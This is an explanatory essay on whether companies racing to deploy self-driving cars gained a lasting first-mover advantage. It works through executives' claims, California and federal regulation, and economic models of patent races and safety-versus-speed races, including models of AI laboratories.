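# Did racing to deploy autonomous vehicles reward the fastest movers?

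## The belief that the first self-driving company would win

A self-driving car uses cameras, radar, often lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and software to do some or all of a human driver's work. In the second half of the 2010s, several dozen companies were developing the technology. They included Google, whose project became a separate company, Waymo; the ride-hailing company Uber; and carmakers such as General Motors (GM) and Tesla. The companies hoped to make much of their money from robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers under automated control, because they would not have to pay drivers. Bloomberg, in *Who's Winning the Self-Driving Car Race?* (2018), reported a Goldman Sachs forecast that robotaxis would help lift ride-hailing revenue from $5 billion to $285 billion by 2030.

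Many of the people running these companies expected a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain in profit or market share that a firm gets by entering before its rivals. In August 2016 Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, told Carson in *Travis Kalanick on Uber's bet on self-driving cars* that Uber had to be at least "tied for first". Otherwise, he said, whoever was ahead would roll out a far cheaper or far better ride service, and "then Uber is no longer a thing". He admitted that Uber was behind. Jeff Holden, Uber's head of product, thought Uber might not need to be the very first, but he did not expect the technology to be "evenly distributed" among competitors (Fortune, 2016).

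Private messages and notes from earlier in 2016 came out at the 2018 trial of Waymo's trade secrets case against Uber. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had left Google's project to found the self-driving truck company Otto, texted Kalanick that they were in a race and needed "to take all the shortcuts we can find". Quartz, in *Uber's internal memos remind us not to detail shady-sounding schemes in writing*, also printed an Uber manager's notes of Kalanick's priorities, among them "going slower is NOT an option anymore". Waymo's lawyers chose these lines for a jury, and none of the lines mentions testing or safeguards. They are good evidence that Uber was in a hurry, but they don't show that anyone had decided to trade safety for speed.

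### Dan Ammann's case for a lasting lead

Dan Ammann, then GM's president, gave investors a more careful argument on 30 November 2017. GM had bought the start-up Cruise the year before for more than $1 billion and planned to launch robotaxis in several big cities in 2019. That was two years ahead of Ford's target, and Ammann called GM a "first mover" (Jenkins, 2017, *GM Wants to Bring an Uber-Like Self-Driving Car Service to Big Cities*).

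Fox Business set out his reasoning in *Why General Motors Thinks the First Self-Driving Company Will Win Big*. The software learns from what the cars encounter on the road, and because the cars share a network, a lesson from one car reaches all the others. A bigger fleet therefore improves faster. GM meant to launch once its system was safer than a human driver in a complex city, but it expected the system to improve a great deal after that, and it expected the company with the most cars on the road to get most of that improvement.

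GM believed that ride-hailing with human drivers had not become a winner-take-all business because the driving did not set one service apart from another. GM expected automated cars to change that. The ride would get better and cheaper as the software improved, and the company with the best software could "open up a significant gap versus competition". Better and cheaper rides would presumably attract more passengers and pay for more cars, which would help improve the software further. "Getting first onto that learning curve is pretty important," Ammann said, according to the Associated Press.

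The expected revenue was large enough to make a small lead worth having. Ammann told investors that one self-driving car could eventually bring in several hundred thousand dollars over its life, compared with the average of about $30,000 that GM earned from selling a car, according to The Star's report, *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019* (2017). Brian Collie of Boston Consulting Group told Bloomberg that being early also has a benefit that doesn't depend on learning, because the first company on the road earns consumers' trust and its brand gains value.

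Ammann believed in a first-mover advantage but did not argue for cutting corners. At the same event, he said that passenger safety would be "the deciding factor" in when GM took the driver out, as Fortune (2017) reported. GM's shares fell 1.6 percent that afternoon while the broader market rose, which suggests that investors were not immediately persuaded, though they may have already priced in the plans.

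### Room for several firms

A year earlier, the Fox Business writer had argued that self-driving systems would soon be a commodity, like antilock brakes, because so many serious efforts were under way. Ammann's point about learning changed the writer's mind, though the writer also disclosed owning GM shares. But Laura Schewel, who ran a transport data company, told Jenkins that GM was doing nothing "that Uber and Lyft couldn't catch up on", and Lyft maintained that the market had room for more than one company.

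In *Winner-takes-all effects in autonomous cars*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans gave the most detailed account of how data might help the leader. He accepted that it gives some advantage. Every car that drives a mapped road also checks and updates the map, so a company with 500,000 cars will have fresher maps than one with 10,000. Records of how people behave in traffic help the software predict what they will do next. But driving seems to have a limit to how much it can improve, unlike search engines, which can go on improving almost without end. If a car can drive in Naples for a year without getting confused, there is not much left to improve, and any rival that collects enough data to reach the same point has caught up. Smaller companies might also pool their maps, and simulation makes experience less dependent on fleet size. Waymo reported a billion simulated miles in 2016, about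 19 million a week, when Evans put its real driving at 25,000 miles a week. Real driving still matters because it makes the simulation more accurate. Evans thought the market could end up with anywhere from Waymo alone to five or ten viable suppliers.

So Ammann and his critics disagreed less about whether fleets improve with experience than about when the improvements become too small to matter. If that happens early, the fifth company to enter the market can offer much the same ride as the first.

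In *Best To Be First?*, Gurbaxani compared the history of the search engine and car industries. One search engine held 87 percent of the US market, while the world had well over 60 car brands. Cars last about 11 years, so self-driving ones would take decades to replace the rest, and a cautious company such as Toyota had time to wait. This argument is persuasive for cars that people buy but weaker for robotaxis, because a ride-hailing network with more cars nearby can pick people up sooner.

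Self-driving cars account for 0.1 percent of rideshare trips worldwide, by Uber's figure, which is too few to settle the dispute. *Mobility's new Big Three* (Axios, 2026) describes the data from nearly 3.2 million Teslas on US roads as Tesla's advantage, which is Ammann's argument applied to a different fleet. Uber has reversed the position it held under Kalanick. His successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, doubts that the winner will take all, according to Wccftech. Uber has an interest in that view, since a middleman does best with many suppliers, and its platform has more than 20 self-driving partners, according to *Uber sees opportunity, not threat, in robotaxis* (Axios, 2026).

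### Three claims

A company that weakens its safety work in order to win needs more than Ammann's argument. A safety shortcut is a test, safeguard or disclosure that a company skips or weakens to reach a milestone sooner. Taking one makes commercial sense if these claims hold:

1. Early deployment brings a lasting advantage.
2. Safety shortcuts bring earlier deployment.
3. The advantage exceeds the expected cost of the shortcuts.

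Each claim can be false while the others are true. Rivals may catch up within two years, but the brief lead may still have earned enough to justify a small risk. A lead may be very valuable, but shortcuts may fail to deliver it because a poorly tested car crashes and the company launches later than a careful rival. Or the shortcuts may work and the lead may last, but the bet may still be a bad one because a single accident could end the programme.

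Simple arithmetic shows what the third claim requires. Let V be the extra value to a company of being first, and p the amount by which a shortcut raises its chance of being first. Let L be what a serious accident would cost the company, and q the amount by which the shortcut raises the chance of one. The shortcut pays if p × V is greater than q × L. Suppose, using invented numbers, that V and L are both $10 billion and p is 5 percentage points, so the expected gain is $500 million. If q is 2 points, the expected cost is $200 million and the shortcut pays. If q is 6 points, the expected cost is $600 million and it does not. An executive would have to tell whether q was closer to 2 points or 6 before the car had driven enough miles to measure it.

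L also excludes harm to anyone other than the company, so a shortcut can pass the company's test and still do more harm than good. People in and around the car bear the injuries. Competitors suffer too if one company's crash turns the public or regulators against all of them. This is a shared hazard, a risk that one competitor creates and all competitors bear.

### "Fastest" and "rewarded"

Whether racing paid also depends on what counts as fast. The word can mean any of these:

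- first to start research;
- first to carry the public without a driver;
- fastest to add vehicles and cities;
- least testing before each step.

Only the last of these is carelessness, and a company can lead on one measure while trailing on another. When Uber offered the public rides in Pittsburgh in 2016, Fortune credited it with beating its competitors to putting a self-driving fleet on the road. But Kalanick said Uber was behind on the technology, and two engineers sat in the front of each car. By May 2018, Waymo had driven more than 5 million miles on public roads, according to Bloomberg's count, but had not yet begun its commercial service in Phoenix.

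"Rewarded" is just as vague. It could mean that a programme survived, won a large share of the market, earned a profit or reached a high valuation. A high valuation is not evidence of profit. Waymo raised $16 billion in early 2026 on the strength of what investors expected it to become. Founders and early investors can also do well out of a programme that fails. Levandowski left Google in January 2016, and Uber bought Otto a few months later for $680 million, as the Associated Press reported in *Ex-Uber CEO Weaves Tale Of Google Betrayal In Legal Battle*. Cruise's owners sold to GM at a ten-figure price eight years before GM stopped funding its robotaxis, a decision that S&P Global attributed to the cost of scaling up in an increasingly competitive market. A founder who hopes to sell needs to look fast to a buyer, who then takes on most of the risk that the cars never make money.

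### Who is driving

Engineers grade automation on a scale that ends at Level 5. Level 2 driver assistance steers and brakes while a human remains responsible. Tesla's Autopilot is Level 2, as is the package it sells as FSD (Supervised), which had 1.1 million subscribers in April 2026. A Level 4 car can drive without human help, but only on the routes or in the area its developer has prepared. A Level 5 car would not have that limit.

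Companies usually test a Level 4 system with a safety driver, who sits in the vehicle and takes over if the automated system fails. The Pittsburgh engineers were doing this job. A driverless car has nobody on board responsible for driving. Some arrangements fall between the two. In late 2017 Waymo was preparing to test cars in Phoenix with an employee in the back seat who could press a button to stop the car but could not steer. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin with an employee in the front passenger seat and a team of remote operators. In both cases nobody sat behind the wheel but an employee on board monitored the drive, so a claim to have gone "driverless" needs checking against who was in the car and what they could do.

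### Who can stop a service

How far a failed shortcut sets a company back depends partly on regulators. In California, where much of the testing has taken place, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a self-driving car may use public roads. Under rules it adopted in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then test driverless, and only then apply to deploy commercially. Each testing stage requires at least 50,000 miles for ordinary cars, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). That is not much, since GM drove 132,000 test miles in the state in 2017, and a company driving at that rate would finish a stage in under five months. The safety case is probably the harder requirement. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle and its operation are safe,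 and the DMV may show it to outside experts, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

The DMV can suspend a permit. It did so twice with the developer Pony.ai, which has since moved its operations out of California, according to a State Assembly analysis. The DMV can also limit a fleet's size or speed, or where and in what weather it drives. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets.

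Before it can charge passengers, a company also needs permission from a second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates transport for hire. Cities have much less say, and local transport officials in San Diego were asking for more control in November 2026, as Murga (2026) reported in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*.

The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigates possible defects but does not license robotaxi services. It can require a recall, a formal correction of a safety defect, which for these cars often means a software update. Companies usually file recalls themselves. Waymo did so in June 2026, after *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* in Roads & Bridges counted 13 incidents involving closed freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's file on the recall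 (2026), Waymo's internal safety board decided on it on 8 June, the company began updating the software on 16 June, and its cars started returning to freeways on 25 June. Waymo had taken them off freeways before the recall, but city service could continue. The November incident on Highway 101 came less than five months later. A recall can therefore be cheap and quick, while a DMV order can close part of a market until the DMV is satisfied. For a company weighing a shortcut, the value of L depends heavily on which it expects.

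### What kinds of evidence bear on the claims

Economists' models of innovation races show the assumptions under which moving first or taking risks is worthwhile, but cannot establish that robotaxi companies met them. Laboratory experiments show how people behave when speed competes with safety, though for small stakes. Studies of pioneers in other industries come closest to testing whether the first company wins, provided the researchers also counted the pioneers that disappeared. Official investigations describe what happened inside Uber and Cruise in more detail than any outsider could, but because they begin after something has gone wrong, they cannot show how often companies took shortcuts without anything going wrong. The operating records of Waymo and Tesla show the results of two different approaches, but two companies are far too few to isolate the effect of speed. How much of this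 applies to the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models depends on whether their lead would last longer than a carmaker's, and on who would bear the consequences if a shortcut failed.

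## What patent-race theory says about moving first

Economists' standard model of a contest like the one Kalanick described is the patent race, in which firms spend money to invent first and the first to succeed takes all or most of the prize. These models can't settle whether self-driving was such a race, but they make explicit the assumptions that Ammann and his critics mostly left unstated, and a small change in those assumptions can reverse the result. In the models below, firms move faster by spending more. Later models build on these by letting firms also move faster by sacrificing safety.

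### A race decided by chance

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) contains the simplest version. Each firm pays for research once, at the start, and its research succeeds at a random moment. Paying more raises the firm's success rate, h. A rate of 0.5 a year means roughly a 1 percent chance of success in any week and an average wait of two years. The first firm to succeed gets a prize worth V on that day and the others get nothing, so V is again the extra value of being first.

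A firm can win t years from now only if nobody has succeeded before then. The chance of that is e^(−(h + a)t), where a is the combined rate of the firm's rivals. The chance that the firm then succeeds in the next short interval, dt, is h × dt. A prize that arrives at time t is worth V × e^(−rt) today, where r is the discount rate. Multiplying these together and adding up over all future dates gives the expected prize:

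V × h / (r + h + a)

The firm's expected profit is this amount minus what it paid at the start.

Suppose one firm has a rate of 0.5 a year, its only rival has a rate of 0.25, and r is 0.1. The faster firm wins two times in three, because 0.5 is two thirds of the combined rate of 0.75. Its expected prize is 0.5V / 0.85, or about 0.59V, and its rival's is about 0.29V, both before costs. The remaining 0.12V is lost to discounting, since the first success takes 16 months on average. If the slower firm doubled its rate to match the leader's, its expected prize would rise to about 0.45V. It should therefore spend no more than 0.16V on catching up.

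A firm's chance of success in this model depends on what it paid, not on how long it has been working. If nobody has succeeded after ten years, a firm that has been trying all that time is no closer to success than one that started yesterday at the same rate. Vickers (1985) objected in the thesis *Patent Races and Market Structure* that such models are not really models of races, because nobody can be ahead. They also leave out Ammann's learning curve.

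### Whether more rivals make each firm spend more

Loury found that once a race has at least two firms, each additional one makes the others spend less. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption and found that each additional firm makes the others spend more. They assumed that a firm pays a running cost of x a year until somebody wins, so its expected profit becomes (V × h − x) / (r + h + a), minus any fixed cost of starting.

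The results differ because the firms pay at different times. In Loury's model, a firm pays in full before the race begins, so another rival only lowers its chance of recovering the money. In Lee and Wilde's model, a firm keeps paying until someone succeeds, and at each moment it compares winning now with staying in the race. More rivals make staying in the race worth less, because one of them will probably win soon. The firm then gains more from winning now, so it spends faster.

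Suppose the prize is 1, r is 0.1, and a rate of h costs h²/2, paid once in Loury's version and every year in Lee and Wilde's. Going from two firms to four lowers each firm's rate from 0.50 to 0.42 in Loury's version but raises it from 0.70 to 0.86 in Lee and Wilde's. The results conflict less than they seem to because, as Vickers notes, Loury's concerns a lump sum and Lee and Wilde's a yearly rate. With four firms, Lee and Wilde's firms spend faster but for less time, and in this example each firm's expected total spending falls from 0.17 to 0.11.

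Self-driving companies had both kinds of cost: GM paid up front for Cruise, then paid for engineers and test cars every year. The theory therefore doesn't imply that a crowded field always makes companies hurry. It does imply that they waste money. In Loury's model, each firm spends more than would be best for all the firms together, because it counts the prize it might win but not the loss to the rivals it beats. The same is true in Lee and Wilde's version.

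### When a small lead ends the race

In the first model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), a firm's success rate rises with the time it has spent on research. Two firms compete, and one starts earlier. Neither can speed up, and each knows how long the other has been researching. A firm on its own expects a profit, but if both carry on until one succeeds, both expect a loss. Under these assumptions, the later firm drops out immediately, however small the head start.

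The argument works backwards from the end of the race. Research loses money at first, when success is unlikely, and becomes profitable only once a firm has enough experience. The leader is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. After that the leader will not quit, so the follower can expect only losses and must quit instead. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to spend anything on research in the first place. It could have made the discovery first by luck, but it could never have become more likely than the leader to do so.

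If self-driving had met these assumptions, a one-week head start could have won a company the whole market. But the result holds only if the follower cannot jump ahead, and the same paper describes two ways it might.

If research comes in stages, a firm that is behind in the first stage can get lucky, finish it before the leader and become the favourite for the second. The former leader may then drop out. A follower may also have a chance if firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay. In the paper's example, a firm can take no steps, one step or two steps in each period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. When the firms are level and near the end, both take two steps. A follower two or more steps behind gives up. A follower one step behind sometimes gives up and sometimes takes two steps, hoping that the leader has taken only one.

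Suppose the prize is 10, a sprint costs 2, and the leader needs one more step. If the follower sprints while the leader takes a single step, they tie, and each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5. The leader has to choose the cheaper single step exactly 40 percent of the time, because the follower's sprint then earns 0.4 × 5 = 2 on average, which equals its cost. If the leader chose the single step more often, the follower would always sprint. As the delay in learning about rivals shrinks towards zero, the follower's chance to catch up disappears, and a tiny lead again decides the race.

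Uber kept going although Kalanick thought it was behind. That fits a race with stages or hidden progress, but not the model in which a tiny lead is decisive. The race to deploy autonomous vehicles probably had both stages and hidden progress. A working prototype, a driverless car and a citywide service are different achievements, and it was easier for a company to estimate how far a rival's cars had driven than how well they drove.

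### Whether leaders pull away

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) describes two firms that take turns moving towards a finish line, each knowing everything about the other. Usually one firm would find it worthwhile to outdo any effort the other might sensibly make, so the other gives up and the winner proceeds as if it had no rival. Which firm wins depends on how much each values the prize, how patient it is, how efficiently it makes progress and how far it has to go. A firm that is further from the line can still make its rival give up if it values the prize enough.

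Vickers's model gives some support to Uber's decision to compete from behind. In the model, an established firm has an advantage because it only needs to stop its rival from winning, and Uber already had a ride-hailing business to lose. But the advantage depends on the rival knowing this and backing down. The model also assumes no uncertainty about how long the research will take, which is a strange assumption to make about self-driving.

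In patent-race models that include chance, leaders tend to stay ahead. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found the same pattern in a two-stage race.

Vickers worked out a three-stage example with two identical firms. When the leader has one stage left and the follower has two, the leader works at a rate of 0.378V and the follower at 0.250V. The leader therefore has a 60 percent chance of finishing its stage first and winning the race. If the follower finishes its stage first, the firms are level and each has an even chance. This makes the leader's overall chance of winning about 80 percent (60 percent plus half of the remaining 40). With a two-stage lead, the chance is about 94 percent, even though both firms have eased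 off by then.

Knowledge that builds up over time can reverse the pattern. In Doraszelski's *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (2003), a firm's success rate is the sum of two parts, one from its current effort and one from everything it has learned. Some of that knowledge can fade, for example when staff leave. The leader's past work keeps helping even if it slows down, so it can ease off. The follower has less knowledge to draw on, and in time it works harder than the leader. Doraszelski found this by solving the model numerically, and cites evidence from several industries that firms that are behind try to catch up. For example, the Human Genome Project sped up after Celera challenged it in 1998, but Celera, which started as the underdog, still completed its draft first.

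In this model, learning allows the leader to relax, so the model does not necessarily support Ammann's argument. The follower can work less than the leader early on only if each addition to knowledge is worth more than the one before. Ammann comes close to assuming this, whereas Evans expected driving data to matter less and less once a car could handle a city. A follower that works harder than the leader may still lose.

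### How pre-emption uses up the prize

In the models so far, the prize is the same size whenever a firm wins it. A company can also choose whether to launch a product early or late, and *On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) analyzes that kind of choice. The first firm to adopt a new technology takes profit from its rival, but a firm that waits may pay less to adopt it. If the firms commit to their dates in advance, they adopt at different times.

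Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, modeled firms that can respond to each other's moves instead of committing to an adoption date in advance. Each firm then has a reason to pre-empt its rival, which means moving earlier than would otherwise be best to stop the rival from moving first. With two firms, pre-emption removes the whole advantage of being first.

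Suppose the best time to launch a robotaxi service is year 5, when the first company would earn $10 billion over the life of the business. The second company would earn $6 billion whenever the first one launched. Launching sooner means more expensive sensors and less finished software, so being first is worth $9 billion in year 4 and only $6 billion in year 2. Each company would rather launch slightly before the other than risk coming second, so the launch date moves earlier until year 2, when being first is worth no more than being second. The first company has then lost the $4 billion advantage it would have had in year 5.

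This affects the calculation behind safety shortcuts, in which a company compares p × V with q × L. An executive who puts V at $4 billion is using the figure for year 5. If competition with a rival moves the launch up to year 2, V is zero, and no shortcut that carries any risk is worth taking to launch first.

Fudenberg and Tirole's result does not hold in general for more than two firms, and self-driving had many more than two contenders. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) shows that intuitions from the two-firm case can mislead in larger contests. Even with two firms, both may wait and adopt together later if there is little to gain from going first. A firm that could commit to a date might escape the problem, but nothing held GM to its 2019 target or Ford to its 2021 target.

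When firms compete on price, one can dominate the market without making a profit. Riordan and Salant (1994) modeled two such firms that can adopt a series of improvements. One firm makes every adoption, yet the present value of its profits is zero because it has to adopt so early to keep the other out. The result need not hold if the firms compete in some other way, but it is a reason to check robotaxi companies' profits separately from their market share, especially if passengers choose mainly by fare.

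### When the second firm earns more

A second-mover advantage is a gain from entering later, for example by learning from the first firm's mistakes. It can also arise when copying costs less than innovating. *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2014) models two identical firms in a growing market, where the cost of entry differs between the innovator and the imitator. The firms may race to be first, or each may wait for the other to go first. Waiting is more likely when demand is very uncertain. In 2017 nobody knew how many people would ride in driverless cars, or at what price, so other firms had some reason to wait and learn from GM's experience.

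Waiting can also produce a better product. *Better Late Than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) models two firms with access to a steadily improving technology. Each firm chooses when to turn it into a product, and the product's quality is fixed from then on. If the firms can't make their products different enough, they race as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. If they can, one firm enters early with a basic product and has the market to itself for a while. The other keeps developing, enters later with a better product and earns more in total. The early firm accepts this because it can't force its rival to go first.

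Whether the later firm earns more than the earlier one depends on how much customers differ in what they will pay for quality. The formulas in the paper's worked example imply that the later firm earns more only if the keenest customer values quality about 30 times as much as the least keen. Even then, it earns less than 4 percent more. The example shows that the second firm can come out ahead, but gives little reason to expect a large gain.

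The assumption of fixed quality also fits self-driving software poorly. A robotaxi company can update its cars' software after launch, so launching early doesn't lock it into its first version. Sensors and vehicles are harder to replace, so a company may do better by waiting for cheaper or better ones. The model also leaves out accidents, so it doesn't account for what a later firm could learn from an earlier firm's failures.

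### Conditions under which the first firm wins

Taken together, the models support "the first to deploy wins" most strongly under these conditions:

1. There is one prize.
2. There is a clear finish line.
3. The winner can exclude followers.
4. Failure costs a firm only the money it spent.

Self-driving meets none of them fully.

Robotaxi companies compete for many prizes. They launch city by city, so a company that comes second in Phoenix can still be first in Austin. Within a city, the market may be closer to a single prize, since a larger fleet can reach passengers sooner. The technology also improves in many steps, each of which is a new contest. Vickers found that in a sequence of races, fierce competition for customers can make one firm steadily more dominant, while under gentler competition the firms can keep overtaking each other. If this applies to robotaxis, the conditions that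 most favour a lasting lead also push fares down.

A patent has a date on it, but the start of driverless operation is less clear. Companies can use "driverless" loosely, as Waymo did with an employee in the back seat and Tesla did with one in the front passenger seat. A permit is closer to a finish line because a regulator decides who has passed. In Loury's model, however, the winner keeps the prize permanently, while a permit can be suspended, as Pony.ai's was by the DMV.

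No law gives the first robotaxi company the exclusive right to operate in a city. California's permits are open to any company that meets the requirements. Patents and trade secrets can protect a particular sensor or piece of software, and Waymo's lawsuit against Uber showed that copying can be expensive, but neither stops a rival from building a self-driving car in another way. A leader could exclude rivals only through the learning that Ammann described, passengers' loyalty or the size of its fleet. These could all slow a follower down, but they would keep it out only if the leader continued to improve in ways that passengers noticed after the follower's cars had become good enough.

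The last condition is the least realistic. A firm that loses Loury's race loses only its research budget. A car that fails on a public road can kill someone, lead to the loss of the company's permit and turn the public against its competitors. The expected-prize formula has no term for any of this. A company that uses it to decide how fast to go is treating a crash like an unsuccessful experiment, and will go faster than its own interests justify.

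## Models in which firms buy speed with safety

In the models below, a firm can go faster by spending more or by skipping safety work. Whether it skips safety work depends on how much time that saves, how likely an accident is and who gets the prize after an accident. Most of these models are about AI laboratories, but the simpler ones apply to any race in which a careless winner can do damage.

### A single choice of how safe to be

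*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 causes a disaster three times in ten. The losers' shortcuts do no harm because only the winner's AI matters.

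A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. In a commercial race, enmity is high if the winner takes the whole market and low if the losers can still do good business.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

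s = µ / (e × n)

If this exceeds 1, every team is completely safe. When µ is small, the teams are close in capability, so a team can overtake many rivals with a small cut in safety, and they all cut safety more.

If every team's capability is public, the most capable team wins, and its safety level, s, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team could win by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it loses, it expects (1 − e) × s, where e is the enmity between teams. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which the second team would not gain by cutting its own safety to win, which is Δ/e. With maximum enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.25, the winner has a three in four chance of causing a disaster.

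In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. Its safety level then rises in proportion to its capability, so weak teams take the biggest risks. With µ at 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
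| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than safety. For example, with µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because a weak team seldom beats four others. Information also raises the risk, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to gamble.

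Sharing the prize has the same effect as lowering enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by the winner to donate part of its profits. Suppose enmity is 1, the winner gives away half, and the firms consider money going to charity a fifth as bad as a disaster. Enmity then falls in effect to 0.56, and a leader with a lead of 0.25 raises its safety from 0.25 to 0.45. Bova and colleagues also point out that a disaster in this model leaves every firm with nothing, so an accident that killed no one would count if it led to a ban on the technology.

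### A race in many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) puts the danger on the unsafe developer alone. Two developers compete for a prize, B, which takes W rounds of work to win. In each round, a developer can work safely, at a cost of c, or unsafely, which costs nothing and is s times as fast (s now stands for speed). Each round also brings in income, b, which the developers share in proportion to their speed. An unsafe developer may have an accident that wipes out everything it has earned, but not its rival's earnings. The chance of an accident is p for a developer that is always unsafe and half that for one that is unsafe half the time. From here on, p has this meaning, not the gain in the chance of being first. Customers may also find out about unsafe work, in which case the developer loses that round's income.

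The 100 developers in the population tend to copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating their best strategy. Some are always safe, some never are, and others start safe and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round.

If the prize B is large and close, the income from each round hardly matters. Two safe developers each get half the prize after W rounds, or B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast, so each gets s × B/(2W) per round, but keeps it only with probability 1 − p. Safety is therefore better for the pair when (1 − p) × s is less than 1, which means p is above 1 − 1/s.

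Safety spreads only if safe developers earn more than unsafe ones when their payoffs against both kinds of rival are added together. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of 1/2. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, but it earns these s times as fast and only with probability 1 − p, for a total of 3s(1 − p)/2. Safety therefore spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

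With a shortcut that makes development 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, unsafe work earns developers the most and spreads, and above 78 percent, safe work does. In between, developers would earn more if they were all safe, but unsafe work takes over. Han and colleagues found that this middle zone grows when more than two developers compete, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the others.

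If the prize is far away, income from each round matters more, and developers can take fewer risks than would maximize their own payoffs. Suppose b is 4, c is 1, s is 1.5 and customers find out about unsafe work half the time. Whenever p is below a third, the developers would earn more if they were all unsafe, yet safety spreads. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases. But they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out anyone a shortcut might injure, so their conclusion is a poor guide for cars on public roads.

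Self-driving companies were probably in the first kind of race, regardless of when they launched. They earned almost nothing from robotaxis during development, so nearly all the reward lay at the end.

In this game any developer may compete with any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, instead gave a few developers many rivals and most only a few, and unsafe work became much less common. Arranging the developers on a grid, where each had four rivals, made almost no difference, so the drop came from some developers having many more rivals than others.

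### Who gets the prize after an accident

In Han and colleagues' game, a safe developer gets none of the final prize even if its unsafe rival has a setback. In a real market, the safe developer might take over its rival's customers.

Two firms compete for a prize worth 1. Each can be fast, with a success rate of 2, or careful, with a rate of 1. As in Loury's model, a firm's chance of finishing first is its share of the combined rate. A fast firm therefore beats a careful one two times in three, and two firms at the same rate have equal chances. A fast winner has an accident with probability p, and a careful winner never does. There is no discounting, so the only benefit of speed is a better chance of beating the rival.

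In one version, the rival inherits the prize after an accident. In the other, the accident destroys the prize for both firms. These are a firm's expected payoffs:

| The firm | Its rival | If the rival inherits | If the prize is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fast | Careful | 2(1 − p)/3 | 2(1 − p)/3 |
| Careful | Fast | (1 + 2p)/3 | 1/3 |
| Fast | Fast | (1 − p²)/2 | (1 − p)/2 |

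With inheritance, a careful firm facing a fast one wins a third of the time. It also inherits the prize if the fast firm wins and then has an accident, which adds 2p/3. When both firms are fast, each wins half the time and keeps the prize with probability 1 − p, which is worth (1 − p)/2. Each can also inherit the prize, but may then have an accident of its own because it took shortcuts too. Inheritance therefore adds only p(1 − p)/2, for a total of (1 − p²)/2.

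In both versions, a firm facing a careful rival does better by going fast if 2(1 − p)/3 is more than 1/2, which is true when p is below 0.25.

The versions differ when the rival is fast. With inheritance, going fast is then the better choice if (1 − p²)/2 is more than (1 + 2p)/3. This simplifies to 3p² + 4p − 1 < 0, or p below about 0.215. So both firms race below 0.215, and neither does above 0.25. In between, one races and the other is careful, because each does better by choosing the opposite of its rival.

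If an accident destroys the prize, a firm with a fast rival does better by going fast when (1 − p)/2 is more than 1/3, which means that p, the probability of an accident, is below 1/3. Both firms race when p is below 0.25, and neither races when p is above 1/3. Between those values, each firm's best choice is to copy its rival, so the outcome is stable whether both race or both are careful.

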